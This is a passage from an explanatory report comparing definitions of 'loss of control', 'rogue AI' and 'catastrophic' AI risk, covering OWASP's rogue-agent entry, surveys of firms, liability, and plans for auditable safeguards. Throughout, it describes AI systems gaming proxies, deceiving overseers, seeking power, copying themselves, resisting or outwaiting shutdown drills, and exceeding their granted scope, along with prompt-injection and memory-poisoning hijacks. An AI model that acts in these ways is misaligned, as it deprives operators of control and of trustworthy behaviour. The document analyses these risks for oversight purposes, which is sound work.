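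Logarithms make sense here because on an ordinary scale the national threshold would score about 0.00025 out of 100, and a graph would show everything short of a global disaster as a single dot in the corner. The logarithmic scale makes the scenarios visible and keeps them in the right order, but it can't show how much worse one is than another. This matters most for the Bounded category, which takes up 38 points on the graph but runs from $1.4 billion to nearly 400,000 times as much. A company might recover from a loss at the bottom of that range in a few years, while a loss near the top could be worse than any war in history. Stix and colleagues expect later researchers to divide the category further.

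### Whether damage measures control

The graph plots severity against persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the system and the harm it has set in motion. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both, so each scenario has the same score on both axes, and the persistence axis adds no information about control.

Two invented cases show that the financial damage an AI system does can be a poor guide to whether people can control it. In one, a system copies itself onto servers in dozens of countries, and nobody can find or stop all the copies. For two years they do little except use $1 million worth of stolen computing time. The formula gives this a score of 41, well inside Deviation, the category for events that people can easily contain. In the other, a bank's trading system sends out bad orders that cost investors $50 billion in the ten minutes before staff switch it off.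 This scores 73, which falls in Bounded, the category for events that are difficult to contain.

Stix and colleagues use economic damage as a proxy for persistence because the published scenarios rarely give enough detail to estimate persistence separately. They acknowledge that the proxy may be imperfect, but support it with research showing that longer blackouts, heatwaves and banking crises cost more. Those events do damage for as long as they last, whereas a system that nobody can stop may do none for years. Stix and colleagues accept this possibility, describing loss of control as a potentially "creeping problem" in which the damage comes after the chance to prevent it has passed.

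It would be better to grade control separately from damage. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts scenarios by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and grades severity separately in three classes. He notes that losing control for good need not mean extinction or even catastrophe, since people might survive indefinitely in a world they no longer run. The self-copying system would then count as a grave loss of control with little damage so far. The fifth level of the scale in IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* combines failed control mechanisms and useless corrective measures with large-scale harm. This is closer to measuring control than a dollar figure is, but it leaves no obvious place for a system that is beyond correction and has not yet done large-scale harm.

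### Any breach of a safety limit

In STAMP, the engineering method that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, any breach of a safety limit is a loss of control, however minor the damage or easy the recovery. If a warehouse robot enters a walkway reserved for people, its operators have lost control, even if nobody is there and the robot leaves a second later.

The method is designed to find causes. Barrett and colleagues model a person in charge, an operation that contains an AI system, and channels for commands and returning information. The person can fail to give a needed command, give an unneeded one, give one at the wrong time, or keep one in force for too long or too short a time. The analyst then works backwards to possible reasons, such as the AI acting too fast for anyone to respond, the person overestimating what it can do, or the AI hiding its behaviour. Barrett and colleagues tried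 this on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in online chats, and many of their general causes applied.

This approach suits a company that wants to prevent another deleted database. Its engineers would set a limit, such as no changes to live data, and then investigate why only an instruction enforced it. But the definition misses dangers that the limits don't cover. A company that limits spending but not copying would not notice when its agent copied itself. A system can also stay within its limits while disobeying. Barrett and colleagues include among their paths to loss of control an AI system that ignores a command because obeying would breach a safety limit. Judged by its limits, the system has behaved safely, but the person in charge can no longer direct it.

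Their detailed analysis covers only one simple arrangement, in which people directly supervise a system already in operation. It does not cover groups of interacting AI agents, systems that improve themselves or alter their own training, operations with no single controller, or people who deliberately undermine control. They list misaligned goals and deception among the causes, but do not claim to solve alignment or to cover systems at or above human ability. Many of the scenarios that worry AI safety researchers involve at least one element that the analysis leaves out. An organisation could therefore carry out the analysis correctly, fix every problem it found, and still learn little about severe forms of loss of control.

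### Loss of control without an incident

People could also lose control gradually, without any system disobeying them. Suppose a pension agency lets AI systems handle routine claims, then difficult ones, then its investments. At each step the systems do the work well, managers approve the change, and the staff who knew how to do the job leave. After 15 years the agency can still switch the systems off, but doing so would stop payments to millions of people.

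Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that this could happen to a whole civilisation, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues summarise the argument in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Even if no AI system seizes control, incentives could lead economies, cultures and states to drift away from what people want as AI is built into them, until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

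Chin and colleagues think writers on loss of control have neglected such cases because those writers rarely explain what control is. Their own definition of control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people can lose control without an AI system gaining it, for example when a flood of AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. Control also comes in degrees and depends on who is meant to have it and over what, so a company can lose control of one agent and still control its business. This definition explains the slow cases well, but it makes the phrase so broad that, as Chin and colleagues say, loss of control has existed for a long time. An official deciding which events need an emergency response would still need a threshold, which the definition doesn't provide.

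The official definitions differ on whether to include the slow cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets them aside as "passive" loss of control and partly covers them under risks to human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older phrase "no clear path to regaining control" and includes cases where people passively give control away.

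| Definition | Must control be hard to regain? | A coding agent deletes a database | Slow dependence on obedient systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | No | Set aside as "passive" |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* | Yes | No | Yes |
| European Commission | No | Only on a broad reading | Unclear: people could shut the model down but could not afford to |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Yes | No, while systems follow instructions |
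| IST | The operator must be unable to limit the outcome | Doubtful | Only if models depart from their constraints |
| Barrett and colleagues | No | Yes, if it breaches a set limit | Only once the system crosses a limit |
| Chin and colleagues | No | Yes, for that company's goals | Yes |

The Hawley–Blumenthal definition covers a chatbot's recipe but not the pension agency, because it requires the system to do something wrong. Apollo's review does not cover the agency either, because Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment. They considered it too uncertain for their method, which needed outcomes concrete enough to price. That excluded what may be the clearest case of people permanently losing control without dying.

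Gruetzemacher does include gradual disempowerment, as an "accidental" loss of control, and recommends circuit breakers for accidental cases. These are automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading when share prices collapse. They should work well for another of his examples, in which fast-moving AI agents drive each other into a spiral. They would work badly for the pension agency, because no single event would trigger them and the agency can no longer operate with the systems switched off.

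The engineering account is useful here despite its focus on limits. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who know they should take a system offline but will not, because their revenue, services or reputations depend on it. They also adopt a warning from Nancy Leveson, who developed STAMP, that safeguards often decay while nothing goes wrong, and that investigators then blame the event that triggered the accident instead of the decay. They recommend auditing the arrangements for control regularly, before any incident. For the pension agency, that could mean having staff process a week's claims by hand every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a similar idea, "reliance drills", to test whether employees depend too heavily on AI.

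Nobody has a test for a whole society equivalent to the drills that can test one organisation. The Safety Report's experts call it highly speculative that many small losses of autonomy could add up to a wider breakdown, and note that researchers lack methods for detecting or measuring this.

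## "Rogue": from AI acting against humanity to a misbehaving software agent

"Catastrophic" describes an outcome, and "loss of control" describes the position of the people who should be in charge. "Rogue" describes the AI system itself and usually implies something about why it acted as it did.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) described rogue AIs as systems that "pursue goals against our interests". Its authors, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, divided catastrophic risks by cause. People may use AI maliciously, competition may push companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, and organisations may have accidents. These risks also exist with other dangerous technologies, but they considered rogue AI unique to AI because its cause lies inside the system.

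They described four routes by which a system might become rogue:

- **Proxy gaming.** People give a system a measurable stand-in for what they want, and it finds a way to score well on the stand-in alone. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that also awarded points for hitting targets. It learned to circle three targets indefinitely, crashing into other boats and setting itself on fire, and scored more than it could have by following the course.
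- **Goal drift.** A system's aims change as it adapts to new circumstances. For example, something it first sought as a means may become an end in itself, as money does for some people.
- **Power-seeking.** Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and few are reachable for a system that someone has switched off. Even an agent told to fetch coffee has a reason to keep itself running.
- **Deception.** A system behaves well while people are watching, then takes a "treacherous turn" once they stop or can no longer intervene.

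Hendrycks and colleagues called these mechanisms more speculative than the other risks in their paper, and goal drift the most speculative of all.

Their definition was fairly broad. It sets no minimum harm, and "our interests" could mean those of humanity or of whoever is using the system. The severity comes from a further condition, that the system is more intelligent than people and people cannot steer it. One of their examples of how hard AI is to control was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting hateful messages on Twitter within a day of its release in 2016, after internet trolls taught it to. Tay embarrassed Microsoft but did not threaten anyone's survival. Their chapter on malicious use also includes people "unleashing rogue AIs" on purpose, so the cause did not always have to be internal to the system. Without the condition about superior intelligence, the definition could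 cover a faulty AI office assistant.

### Rogue AI as a security product category

In 2024 the cybersecurity company Trend Micro published a series of articles on "Rogue AI", which it defined as AI systems that act against the interests of "their creators, users, or humanity in general". This definition covers systems that act against a single user as well as those that act against humanity. The introductory article opens with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's comparison of AI to a bear that becomes clever enough to escape its cage. It then recommends containing AI more securely with encryption, access rules and monitoring.

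Trend Micro distinguished three kinds of rogue AI. A malicious rogue is one that an attacker installs on someone else's computers, where it does what its designer intended. A subverted rogue is a legitimate AI system that an attacker has redirected to other purposes, for instance by prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the system will read). An accidental rogue results from human error or the limits of the technology, such as poor testing or careless permissions.

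The accidental kind broadens the term most, because it includes systems that give false answers. A shop's chatbot that invents a returns policy would be a rogue AI, although it has no aims of its own, nobody attacked it and the damage may be one refund. The malicious kind also fits the definition poorly, because it serves the attacker, who is both its creator and its user. It counts as rogue only if its victim is taken to represent "humanity in general".

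Trend Micro's *Rogue AI*, the fourth article in the series, shows that the company knew the AI safety sense of "rogue". It quotes a definition from MIT's AI Risk Repository about systems that might use manipulation or deception to seek power or to spread. It argues that security specialists need to ask who caused an AI system to go rogue and whether they meant to, and it describes the resulting threats as "enterprise risks". AI safety researchers use "misalignment" for a mismatch between what a system pursues and what people intend, but Trend Micro also applies it to any system that an attacker has compromised.

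The same article acknowledged that nobody had yet seen an attacker install a malicious AI system in a target's network. This kind of rogue AI, one of the three, was therefore a forecast, although the introductory article had said that rogue AI was "already here".

In *What Trend Micro gets wrong about Rogue AI*, Kranz rejects the term altogether. He argues that AI is a dual-use tool, like the password crackers and network scanners that attackers and defenders have shared for years. In his view, AI products are ordinary software, often badly written and poorly secured, and companies already know how to assess software risks but do it badly. He adds that Trend Micro sells AI-based security tools and has a commercial interest in a frightening new category, which may lead executives to buy products when they should be fixing basic weaknesses.

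This argument is persuasive for the malicious and subverted kinds, in which a person picks the target and uses AI as the means, but less so for the accidental kind, which has no attacker. Kranz could reply that an assistant with carelessly set permissions is just misconfigured software, and often that would be an adequate explanation. It would not explain the racing boat, because that program ran as its developers had built it and learned a strategy that surprised them. Kranz's commercial objection is harder to answer, and it applies to most of the companies that have written about rogue agents since.

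### OWASP's "Rogue Agents"

Trend Micro had complained that the best-known list of security risks for AI language models, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), had no entry for misalignment. OWASP is a nonprofit whose rankings of software risks are a common baseline for corporate security programmes. On 9 December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate list of ten risks for AI agents, the last of which is "Rogue Agents" (ASI10).

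The project's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduced the list in a launch article, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They wrote that some agents had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example was the Replit coding agent that deleted a company's database. They insisted that none of the ten risks was theoretical. Their summary is closer to Hendrycks and colleagues than Trend Micro's definition is, because it describes what the agent itself does and hides.

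Security companies describe the entry a little differently to their customers. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, an online lesson for developers, describes them as malicious or compromised agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope and act "harmfully, deceptively, or parasitically". Each action may look reasonable on its own, and the harm comes from the pattern. The trade publication SC Media also emphasises agents that behave deceptively while their individual actions appear legitimate.

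An agent that an attacker has hijacked falls first under another entry, ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack". Snyk and PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* draw the boundary in nearly the same way: a hijack can cause the problem, but ASI10 covers how the agent behaves afterwards. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction to send customer records to a stranger. An agent that obeys while processing the email has been hijacked, and if it is still sending records a week later, it has also become a rogue agent. Aikido, another security company, gives almost the same example, along with an approval agent that silently lets unsafe actions through and a cost-cutting agent that deletes backups.

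The boundary is less clear in practice, because many agents keep notes between tasks. An agent that saved the attacker's instruction may still be following it a week later. OWASP covers this in a third entry, "Memory & Context Poisoning", which Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe as changing behaviour long after the first interaction. An investigator could clear the agent's memory and see whether the behaviour stops. If it does, the cause was a stored instruction, and calling the agent "rogue" adds little to the explanation.

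Snyk illustrates the entry with a fictional agent called Indexer, which builds a company's search index from approved documents. Indexer reads a planted page that looks like a memo from another team. According to the page, an index should err towards broad coverage, and frequently opened documents are the most valuable. Although the page contains no instructions, Indexer takes this as guidance about its own job and begins following links to other files, which its permissions allow. Other agents come to rely on the larger index, including one that certifies compliance. Indexer then ranks security advisories low because few people open them, and a compliance review misses a known vulnerability. Investigators find an authenticated agent using approved tools, with every action logged and no policy broken.

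Network engineers call a wireless access point rogue because nobody authorised it to be there. Indexer is fully authorised, but the purpose it serves has changed. Snyk says that such an agent may optimise a measurable "proxy" instead of the real goal, which is proxy gaming, and PointGuard AI lists "goal drift and scheming" among the typical patterns. Security writers have probably borrowed this account of how a system goes wrong from AI safety, and they have combined it with their own concern with authorisation. With "catastrophic", they mostly kept a meaning they already had.

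Snyk's main proposed remedy is a machine-readable statement of what the agent is for, including which inputs it should use and which outputs it should produce. Other software blocks anything outside the statement, even actions that the agent's permissions allow. This would have stopped Indexer at the first linked file. Snyk also recommends tracking which systems depend on an agent, checking that important documents remain findable, and having a way to shut the agent down that preserves its memory for investigators. It acknowledges that enforceable statements of purpose are still an emerging practice and that most teams have never written one. A second agent can watch the first, but it may drift too, so it should have a narrower task and no power except to raise an alarm.

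These measures suit an agent whose behaviour changes visibly. Monitoring would do less against the treacherous turn, because a deceptive system would behave well as long as it expected someone to be watching.

### One entry, three paraphrases

Most companies will meet ASI10 through a supplier's summary, and the summaries differ on what makes an agent rogue.

Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) gives the narrowest definition of "rogue". It begins with "compromised agents", so someone must have interfered with the agent first. It also keeps the most from the older meaning, since these agents may be "pursuing hidden, deceptive goals". A later passage adds that a rogue agent continues its unauthorised actions on its own after the original malicious source is gone.

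Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes rogue agents in two ways. In its summary of all ten risks, they are "compromised or malicious" and may collude, copy themselves or take over workflows. The summary does not specify whether "malicious" means that an attacker built the agent or that the agent has harmful aims of its own. The guide's page on ASI10 also covers agents that become "misaligned through cumulative errors", with no attacker involved. That page warns that the agent may deceive people but does not mention hidden goals.

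Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* refers to agents "drifting or being compromised" in ways that cause harmful behaviour beyond their intended scope. This is the mildest of the three definitions, since an agent can qualify just by drifting, without hidden goals or deception. Microsoft had access to OWASP's original wording, because members of its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, helped review OWASP's list before publication.

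| Source | What the agent acts against | Must someone have attacked or misused it? | Hidden or independent goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "Our interests" | No | Yes; deception is one route |
| Trend Micro | The interests of creators, users or humanity | No; one kind is accidental | Not required |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Not specified | No | "Concealment" and "self-directed action" |
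| Auth0 | Its intended scope | Yes | Possible |
| Palo Alto Networks, summary | Its intended goals | Yes, unless "malicious" means the agent's own aims | Not mentioned |
| Palo Alto Networks, page on ASI10 | Its intended function | No; errors can build up | It may deceive people |
| Microsoft | Its intended scope | No; drifting is enough | Not mentioned |

These differences affect which agents a company would count as rogue. Suppose Aikido's cost-cutting agent deletes the backups because they are expensive to store. It hides nothing, and nobody has compromised it. That last fact means it isn't rogue under Auth0's definition, but it could be under the one on Palo Alto Networks' detailed page. Under Microsoft's wording, the agent would be rogue if it began deleting backups after months of good work, because it would have drifted, but not if it made the same deletions because it misunderstood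 its task on the first day.

The recommended safeguards do not always match the definitions. Palo Alto Networks advises blocking a rogue agent's contact with command-and-control servers, the computers from which attackers direct machines they have taken over, but an agent that has gone wrong through its own accumulated errors has no such server to contact. Microsoft notes that agents built with its Copilot Studio cannot change their own logic unless someone republishes them, which is relevant to drift. But when it describes how its products detect ASI10, it mentions only "compromised agents". Each company recommends something it sells. Auth0, for example, manages logins and identities, and it recommends revoking the agent's credentials. The advice may still be sound, but a reader who learned about the risk only from a supplier could easily mistake the part that the supplier's product addresses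 for the whole risk.

### What firms said in two surveys

On 27 September 2026, at least two publications reported that more than half of British companies had seen an AI agent go "rogue". *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) had the subtitle "Don't say Skynet", a reference to the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The joke depends on readers connecting a company's misbehaving software with the end of the world.

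The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports on a poll that Harris conducted for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. Harris surveyed 685 chief information officers (CIOs), the executives in charge of a company's technology, in eight countries. In Britain, 53% had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries.

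The word "rogue" most likely came from the headline writers. The finding is about breaking company policy, and Faye Murray, the Dataiku executive whose comments the article reports, referred to policy violations. The News International uses "rogue" only in its headline, its subtitle and the reporter's commentary. But the article does not reproduce the survey question, so the CIOs may have seen the word in the questionnaire. Breaking company policy is a much weaker criterion than any definition in the table that involves hidden goals. An agent could meet it by emailing a customer at the weekend against the rules, if the customer complained.

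"UK firms" is also too broad, because the respondents were CIOs and most British companies are too small to have one. The News International does not give the number of British respondents. If Harris surveyed roughly equal numbers in each country, there were about 86, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The British result would probably still differ from the overall average, but the true share might not be "over half". The difference may arise because British companies govern their agents worse, use more of them, or have CIOs who are more willing to admit to problems.

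Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, conducted the other survey for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports the results from 202 technology and security leaders without using "rogue". TechInformed gives the criterion more fully, as an agent acting outside "its intended scope or authorized access". The respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were already deploying or evaluating AI agents, so the 65% does not describe companies in general.

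The 65% also includes near misses. In TechInformed's breakdown, 29% of respondents reported a measurable impact on their organisation, and 36% reported a near miss that somebody caught in time.

| | Harris for Dataiku | EMA for Cequence |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 685 CIOs in eight countries | 202 technology and security leaders at large organisations |
| Reported event | An agent broke company policy | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access |
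| With an effect on the business | 31% overall, 53% in Britain | 29% |
| Near misses | Not reported | 36% |
| "Rogue" in press reports | Yes, in headlines | No, in Mascellino's |

Without the near misses, the two surveys nearly agree, at 31% and 29%. Their questions and respondents differ, so the match may be partly luck, but these figures are more believable than 53% or 65%. About three in ten of these executives knew of an agent that had broken a rule or exceeded its role with some effect on the business. The figures don't show how many of the agents had been hijacked, had too much access, or had found a harmful shortcut by themselves, which are the cases that the definitions of "rogue" are meant to separate.

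The EMA results suggest that access was often part of the problem. Cequence emphasises in its announcement that 94% of respondents were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, while only 33% gave agents the minimum access their work required. Mascellino adds that only 34% checked whether an agent was authorised at the moment it acted. Many others relied on standing permissions, occasional reviews or inherited access. Under such an arrangement, an agent can exceed its intended scope without bypassing any safeguard, because nobody has set a limit to enforce that scope.

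### Who is responsible for a rogue agent

In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, objected that such language shifts responsibility from companies to their tools. The EMA survey partly supports his objection. If an agent deletes files it never needed to reach, "the agent went rogue" and "the company gave it access it did not need" can both be true, but only the second identifies somebody who could have prevented the deletion. Security companies sometimes use the language he objects to. Palo Alto Networks, for example, writes that sometimes "the threat isn't an external attacker, but the agent itself".

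Others in the industry use the same vocabulary to demand more of companies. Microsoft concludes that organisations should treat agents as "managed, auditable applications". Dataiku's chief executive, Florian Douetteau, blamed the AI industry for leading customers to believe that these systems could run by themselves. To test whether "rogue" makes people blame companies less, a researcher could give two groups the same incident report, with the word in only one version, and ask each group who should pay.

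A stronger reply to Ferguson is that an account that leaves out the system's own choices can get the cause wrong. Suppose two companies give their agents the same task, instructions and excessive access. One agent deletes the files, while the other, built on a different model, stops to ask. Both had the same access, so the difference must come partly from how each model selects actions. Similarly, the racing boat circled because of a strategy that none of its developers had chosen. A system can make choices in this sense without being conscious or deserving blame.

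The party that causes harm may therefore not be the party responsible for it. An employer is usually liable for what employees do in the course of their work, even when the employee made the decision. But employers can often escape liability when an employee was acting for their own purposes outside the job, and "acted beyond its intended scope" sounds very much like that defence. In that case the victim can at least sue the employee. An AI agent has no money and cannot be a defendant, so if courts accepted the same excuse for software, the victim might have nobody to sue. Ferguson's worry is most serious here, and it is more about the legal consequences of the word "rogue" than its accuracy.

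Hacking law has a similar gap. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, testified about its limits at a Senate hearing on "Rogue AI". The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies when somebody intentionally gets into a computer without authorisation. If an agent breaks into another company's server because that is the quickest way to finish an ordinary task, its user may not have expected it to, and its developer may not have known about the task. Prosecutors could struggle to find a person with the necessary intent. The Act also rules out civil suits under it for negligently designed software, so the server's owner might have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

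The FTC can act more easily when consumers are harmed, because it can treat a business practice as unfair without proving that the company intended harm. But the company responsible could be the developer that trained the model or the deployer that gave the agent its access. To decide between them, an investigator has to establish what the agent did and why, including whether the developer knew its model tended to take such shortcuts and whether the deployer could have blocked this one.

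## How a catastrophic scenario is turned into an auditable safeguard

Before an AI agent does any harm, an auditor can check whether the company could stop it, but only if there is something definite to check, such as a shutdown switch and a record of its last test. The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that writes security guidance for cloud computing, is trying to draw up such checks for the worst things AI might do. Its *Catastrophic Risk Annex* page describes the aim as "turning existential AI concern into auditable controls", where "controls" is the standards writers' word for safeguards.

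### The Matrix and the register

The Annex will extend the AI Controls Matrix, the Alliance's catalogue of safeguards for AI systems that run in the cloud. Version 1.1 has 247 objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*. A company picks the objectives that fit its role, whether it trains a model, rents out servers, builds an application or uses one. The Alliance also supplies auditing guidelines and a questionnaire of 320 questions.

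Companies publish their results in the public register of STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), where customers can consult them. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains that at Level 1 of the AI version, a company answers the questionnaire itself, without an outside auditor. It can also submit its answers to an automated grader called Valid-AI-ted, which awards a badge if they score well enough. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) reports that when the Alliance introduced the grader for ordinary cloud services, its members could submit as often as they liked for free. On those terms, a company can keep rewriting its answers until they pass, which makes the badge weaker evidence about its system than about its answers.

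Level 2 involves an outside audit. One accepted route is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. The Cloud Security Alliance itself describes the standard as showing that "the management system exists". A certified company may have a sound procedure for deciding whether its AI agent needs a shutdown switch, but the certificate does not show that the agent stops when somebody uses it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic was among the first companies to post an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the register. That certificate covers how Anthropic manages its AI work and is not a finding about how Claude behaves.

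The Matrix is supposed to fill this gap by adding specific safeguards. When the Alliance launched Level 2 in November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a score from Valid-AI-ted, an automated grader. Only the certificate required an outside auditor, so the grader was the only check on what the company wrote about its specific safeguards. In *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, the Alliance described this as a way to meet an immediate need while the industry developed better assessment methods. It has since allowed companies to qualify through two older kinds of security audit as well.

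### What the Alliance plans to publish

The Alliance announced the Annex in April 2026. The launch article, *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), states that the risks "are not traditional enterprise incidents" and describes them as potentially "large-scale, irreversible, and society-wide". It gives no figure for deaths or losses, but its sense of "catastrophic" is still stricter than the one in California's law, which does not require the harm to be irreversible. The Alliance, which usually works on corporate security, therefore started with a meaning close to the one used in AI safety.

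The article set out four phases:

- **June to September 2026.** Experts turn catastrophic scenarios into written safeguards, in families such as limits on autonomy, rules for the tools an agent may use, and containment. They also decide what counts as evidence, such as logs, incident drills and the results of testers' attacks on the system.
- **October to December 2026.** They write test procedures, so that assessors judge the safeguards consistently.
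- **January to June 2027.** AI labs, cloud providers and other companies try out the safeguards in pilot assessments, and assessors learn how to evaluate AI agents.
- **July to December 2027.** Companies' results appear in the STAR register, and the Alliance publishes a report on the state of safeguards against catastrophic AI risk.

By early December 2026 the Alliance appeared to have published none of the Annex's safeguards, scenarios or test procedures. In late November the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation* page, the home page of the charity that runs the project, still listed the project as "Advancing". The three newest publications on that page covered automated security testing, the organisation of security teams and the handling of software flaws.

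Under the April schedule, the first phase should have ended in September. The project page gives the same start and end dates but has drafting continue into 2027, so the lack of a text doesn't prove that the work is late. The page also differs slightly from an August press release, in which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) described three phases and wrote that the experts "will convene"; on the page, they are already at work. No company can yet comply with the Annex or pass an audit against it, because it is still a plan.

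Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of long-term AI safety work, is the project's founding benefactor. The Cloud Security Alliance does not state the amount of its funding on the project page. Two Alliance executives, Daniele Catteddu and John Yeoh, lead the work, and a group of specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security is writing the safeguards. The Alliance does not name the group's members on the page, so readers cannot tell how many come from each field.

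The launch article gives examples of what assessors might check: that nobody can bypass human approval, that an agent cannot escalate to unsafe actions, that shutdown switches work "under pressure", and that monitoring picks up unexpected behaviour. All of these checks would be useful against a society-wide disaster, but they would be just as useful to a firm worried about losing its database. A test may therefore give little indication of how large a disaster the original scenario involved.

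### One conversion, step by step

The following example is invented and does not come from the Annex. A power company uses an AI agent to schedule repairs and route electricity around its grid. The company wants an auditor to confirm that it has dealt with the danger of an AI system resisting shutdown.

| Step | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Feared scenario | An AI system prevents people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve its goal once it is off, and they never regain control of the grid |
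| Required property | Authorised staff can stop the agent at any time, whatever it is doing |
| Written safeguard | The company has a mechanism that stops the agent and cancels its access within 60 seconds, and tests it every three months |
| Evidence | Records of the year's four drills, with timings and system logs |
| Auditor's verdict | Safeguard met |

When the company turns the scenario into a property, it drops the reason for the failure. The scenario was about a system with a motive to stay on, but a jammed switch would also violate the property. This is partly an advantage, since engineers can start work without settling whether AI systems will ever have such motives. The property also leaves out scale, and it applies only to the agent on the company's own servers. If the agent had copied itself elsewhere, staff could stop the original and truthfully report success.

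The written safeguard is narrower still. It replaces "at any time" with four times a year and drops "whatever it is doing". It also concerns the equipment the company owns rather than how the agent behaves. Somebody had to choose the 60-second figure, which may be far too long for an agent that can disconnect a city in two seconds. Any tendency to resist shutdown came from the model's training, which is the responsibility of the developer rather than the power company, so an auditor who examines only the power company may never look at that training.

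Drill records are a small sample. If the mechanism failed at random in half of all attempts, it would still pass four drills in a row one time in 16. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time, the company would need 59 successful drills in a row. Even that number is enough only if drills resemble real emergencies, and staff may well schedule drills for times when the agent has little to do.

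The most serious loss comes from an unwritten assumption that the system does not adapt to the safeguard. A fire door behaves the same way in a drill as in a fire, but an AI agent might recognise a drill from its regular date, the test data, or a calendar it has permission to read. An agent trying to avoid permanent shutdown would have a reason to cooperate with the drill, because a failure would lead engineers to repair the switch or replace the agent. This is the "treacherous turn" that Hendrycks and colleagues described, applied to a compliance exercise. More drills of the same kind would not help the company distinguish an obedient agent from one waiting to resist a real shutdown, because both would pass.

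A power company could respond that its staff can cut the electricity to the servers whether or not the agent cooperates. That is a good argument for putting the switch where the agent cannot reach it, and a safeguard that specified this would lose much less than the one in the table. But it wouldn't cover what the agent does before anyone decides to use the switch, such as copying itself, hiding a fault, or becoming so essential that switching it off would black out a region. The company could test for some of this by holding unannounced drills during important work, or by giving the agent a strong incentive to stay on and watching what it tries.

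The Annex may end up requiring tests like these. It already lists testers' attacks as a form of evidence, and the phrase "under pressure" suggests conditions harsher than normal operation. But the plan for the second phase mentions resistance to jailbreaks, in which a person tricks a system into ignoring its rules. A safeguard that withstands a hostile person won't necessarily withstand the system it is supposed to restrain. The Cloud Security Alliance also wants assessors to verify that human oversight "cannot be bypassed", which no test can do, because testers can report only that the methods they tried failed.

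A customer who sees only the verdict "met" does not learn which version of the agent the company tested, what the agent was doing at the time, or whether it had access to information about the drill. If the developer updates the model a month later, the records no longer describe the current system. The Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* partly addresses this by recommending an assessment at least once a year and after any significant change. The company would still have to decide whether a routine model update was significant.

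The safeguard left after the five steps is still useful, because the power company knows it can stop its agent quickly under ordinary conditions. Many companies may not know whether they can do the same with their own agents.

### AIUC-1 and catastrophic misuse

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser reports that AIUC positions it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents", after the audit report that American business customers commonly request from software suppliers. Version 1.1 of the Alliance's Matrix includes a table matching its safeguards to AIUC-1's, so a company can use work on one towards the other.

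The January 2026 version of AIUC-1 had 49 requirements under six headings, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. The last heading, "Society", has two. One requires guardrails to stop people from using a company's agent for cyberattacks, and the other requires guardrails against "catastrophic misuse", which includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. "Catastrophic" here refers to what a person might do with the agent. The heading doesn't cover a system that escapes its operators' control, although other requirements deal with unauthorised actions and human intervention. None of the 49 specifically mentions a system that resists shutdown.

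Summaries differ on what a company must do about catastrophic misuse. In LatticeFlow's version, guardrails must be "implemented and documented". CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives the requirement as "Implement or document guardrails", which a company could meet with a document alone. Zeltser supports that reading, advising buyers to look closely at the testing behind the Society requirements because documentation alone can satisfy them.

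LatticeFlow's list also shows which risks outside testers must examine. At least every three months, they must test whether the agent invents facts, gives harmful answers, strays from its subject or misuses its tools. The standard requires a dedicated outside test for "unsanctioned healthcare advice", but not for cyberattacks or catastrophic misuse, the only item it calls catastrophic. Testers could still find a dangerous answer about weapons during the general tests for harmful output, and a company can add weapons to its own list of risks for quarterly testing.

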